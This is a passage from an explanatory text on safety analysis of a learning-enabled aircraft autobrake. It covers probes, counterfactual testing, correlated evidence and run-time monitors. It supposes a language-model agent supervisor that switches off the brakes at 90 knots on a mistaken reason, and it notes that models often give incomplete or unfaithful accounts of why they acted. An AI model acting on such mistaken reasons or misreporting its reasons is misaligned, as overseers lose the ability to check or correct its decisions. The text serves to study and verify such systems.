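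The same probe is much more useful when the false state is common among the landings it examines. *Doctor, what does my positive test mean?* explains that prevalence is a property of the population tested, not of the test. For one prenatal screening test, about 2% of positive results are correct for women aged 20, when the condition affects 1 pregnancy in 1,000, and about 34% are correct for women aged 42, when it affects 1 in 38.

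The engineers can therefore apply the probe only to landings in which the brake command is missing. If half of those landings involve the false state, 95% of the alarms are true. However, the engineers have to measure the probe's accuracy on these landings separately, because they are likely to contain the unusual signals that cause the probe to make errors.

### A supervisor that gives reasons

Suppose a language-model agent supervises the autobrake and can switch it off. Leveson and Thomas analyse the equivalent command for pilots, who can cut power to the Brake System Control Unit. It is unsafe for pilots to do this during normal autobraking, but also unsafe for them to leave the unit on when the brakes behave abnormally. Taking the command away from the agent would therefore prevent it from switching off the autobrake during normal braking, but could leave the autobrake on when the brakes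 behave abnormally.

In one simulated landing, the agent writes that wheel speed is zero, so the aircraft has stopped and no longer needs the autobrake. It then switches the autobrake off while the aircraft is still moving at 90 knots. This explanation gives the engineers a specific fact to change, which the braking network couldn't provide.

They rerun the agent from the same point with a wheel speed of 90 knots and correct any log entries that would contradict the new reading. They run each version 50 times because language models can respond differently to the same input. If the agent switches off the autobrake in 45 runs with the original reading and 3 with the new one, the wheel speed influenced its decision. If it still does so in 43 runs with the new reading, the stated reason had little effect, even if the agent now gives another plausible reason.

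The engineers can also leave the wheel speed at zero and add a GPS speed of 90 knots. If the agent still writes that the aircraft has stopped, it is probably misinterpreting the combined evidence. If it writes that the aircraft is moving and switches off the autobrake anyway, the rule is the more likely cause. Finally, they should change facts that the agent didn't mention, such as the crosswind or a maintenance note about worn brakes, because models often leave out facts that influenced their decisions.

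The table's columns for simulation and internal activity refer to the braking network. The self-report column refers to the agent, whose decision to switch off the autobrake could have the same three causes.

| Candidate cause | Supporting result in simulation | Supporting result from internal activity | Supporting self-report, after checking | Main way the evidence could mislead | Safety requirement |
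|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft represented as stopped | Braking ends when wheel speed reads zero but touchdown signals are normal | Probe reads "stopped"; writing in "rolling" restores braking | Agent says the aircraft has stopped, and leaves the autobrake on when the speed is corrected | The probe may only be reading wheel speed | Confirm a stop with a speed measurement that doesn't come from the wheels |
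| Aircraft represented as airborne | Braking is absent while touchdown signals are missing or late | Probe reads "airborne"; writing in "rolling" restores braking | Agent says the aircraft is flying, and leaves the autobrake on when touchdown is confirmed | Slow wheels may have produced "stopped" instead | Confirm touchdown with a source independent of the wheels and landing-gear switches |
| State correct, but no braking | Failure continues with correct signals and depends on another condition, such as crosswind | Probe reads "rolling"; the network doesn't brake | Agent says the aircraft is rolling and gives another reason, which proves to affect its decision | The network may not use the state that the probe reads | Command braking by a fixed deadline in every landing roll, including in a crosswind |

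### When the sources agree

The case for "stopped" looks strong if the simulations, the probe and the agent all suggest it, but their agreement counts for less if the same mistake could affect all three. Thomas gives the example of a Mars Polar Lander safety assessment that treats a false touchdown as a one-in-a-billion event because three sensors would have to fail together. Vibration from the legs could trigger all three sensors at once without any of them failing.

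To calculate the effect for two probes, suppose both have the accuracy given above and both raise an alarm on the same landing.

| Relationship between the probes | Chance that the false state is real |
|---|---|
| Their errors are independent | 27% |
| The second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 3.5% |
| The second always gives the same result as the first | 2% |

Two probes trained on the same landings could easily be closer to the bottom row than the top. The engineers also use the same simulator to test the network's behaviour, train the probe and check the edits. If the simulator models hydroplaning badly, all of these results could agree and still be wrong about a real wet runway.

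The agent's explanation may not be independent either. The agent receives the same wheel-speed signal as the braking network, so one bad reading can affect both. The *STPA Handbook* is also public, so a language model may have learned about hydroplaning from the same text the analysts got the idea from.

The engineers can make agreement more informative by keeping some landings out of all training and earlier tests, then testing their conclusion on those landings. They can also use a second simulator or recorded flights, and have someone who hasn't read the agent's explanation design some of the tests.

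### When the cause stays unknown

The evidence may still be inconclusive. For example, the edits might restore braking in half of the failed landings, and the probe might give different results in different layers. The analysts should then keep all three loss scenarios open, including the less likely ones. More than one may be correct, since the network could fail for different reasons in different landings.

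They can still write requirements that apply whatever the cause. The Handbook requires the autobrake to brake within a set time after touchdown but leaves the number blank. The engineers can estimate it without knowing anything about the network:

longest safe delay = (*d* − *v*²/2*a*) / *v*

where *d* is the length of runway left, *v* is the aircraft's speed and *a* is the deceleration that the brakes can achieve. At 70 metres per second with 1,800 metres left, brakes that provide 3 metres per second squared allow a delay of 14 seconds. On a wet runway that halves the deceleration, the limit is 2.4 seconds. The formula leaves out air resistance and reverse thrust, which would allow more time.

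A run-time assurance mechanism could then apply the brakes if the network missed the deadline. It would need its own evidence that the aircraft had landed, perhaps from a radar altimeter, and a way to recognise a takeoff. The Handbook forbids the automatic system from applying the wheel brakes while the engines produce forward thrust. This rule would help prevent braking during takeoff.

But this backup mechanism could also block necessary braking. The Handbook describes a Tupolev landing in Moscow in 2012 in which the weight-on-wheels switches didn't activate in a crosswind, so the thrust reversers didn't deploy. Expecting reverse thrust, the pilots increased engine power, which accelerated the aircraft towards an embankment. With forward thrust applied, the backup mechanism would also have prevented automatic braking, so the engineers have to analyse it with STPA too.

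In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) derive requirements for an unknown network more systematically. They modelled TaxiNet's controller and the aircraft's movement, left out the network, and assumed that its position estimates could be arbitrarily wrong. A program worked backward from the unsafe states to find the least restrictive condition on the estimates that would keep the aircraft safe. The condition allowed some errors because they still led to safe steering. It needed only seven states for a coarse model with 99.

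For the autobrake, engineers would instead derive a condition on the sequence of brake commands. A monitor could enforce this condition during landings, but might intervene often. In Păsăreanu and colleagues' model, the probability that TaxiNet would violate its condition approached 1 as the aircraft taxied longer, although it rose more slowly with a more accurate network.

The manufacturer can also limit the conditions in which the network operates. On the wet runway, a backup mechanism would have 2.4 seconds to detect the missing command and act, so the manufacturer might allow the network to brake only on dry runways above a certain length and in moderate crosswinds. Pilots would brake manually in all other conditions. Wheels can still lock on a dry runway, so the limit doesn't remove the "stopped" scenario.

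If the engineers retrain the network, they have to repeat the analysis. Fremont and colleagues raised TaxiNet's success rate from 55% to 82% by training it on more varied images. Another version, trained with more emphasis on a difficult runway intersection, reached 86% but did worse on the rest of the runway. When they trained the 82% version further with added images of the intersection, its success rate fell to 73%.

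The autobrake's engineers would therefore rerun the takeoffs and all the landings, including those the old network passed. They would also need to train and check new probes, because the new network may represent "stopped" with a different pattern of activity. If the brake command is still missing, the cause may be different.
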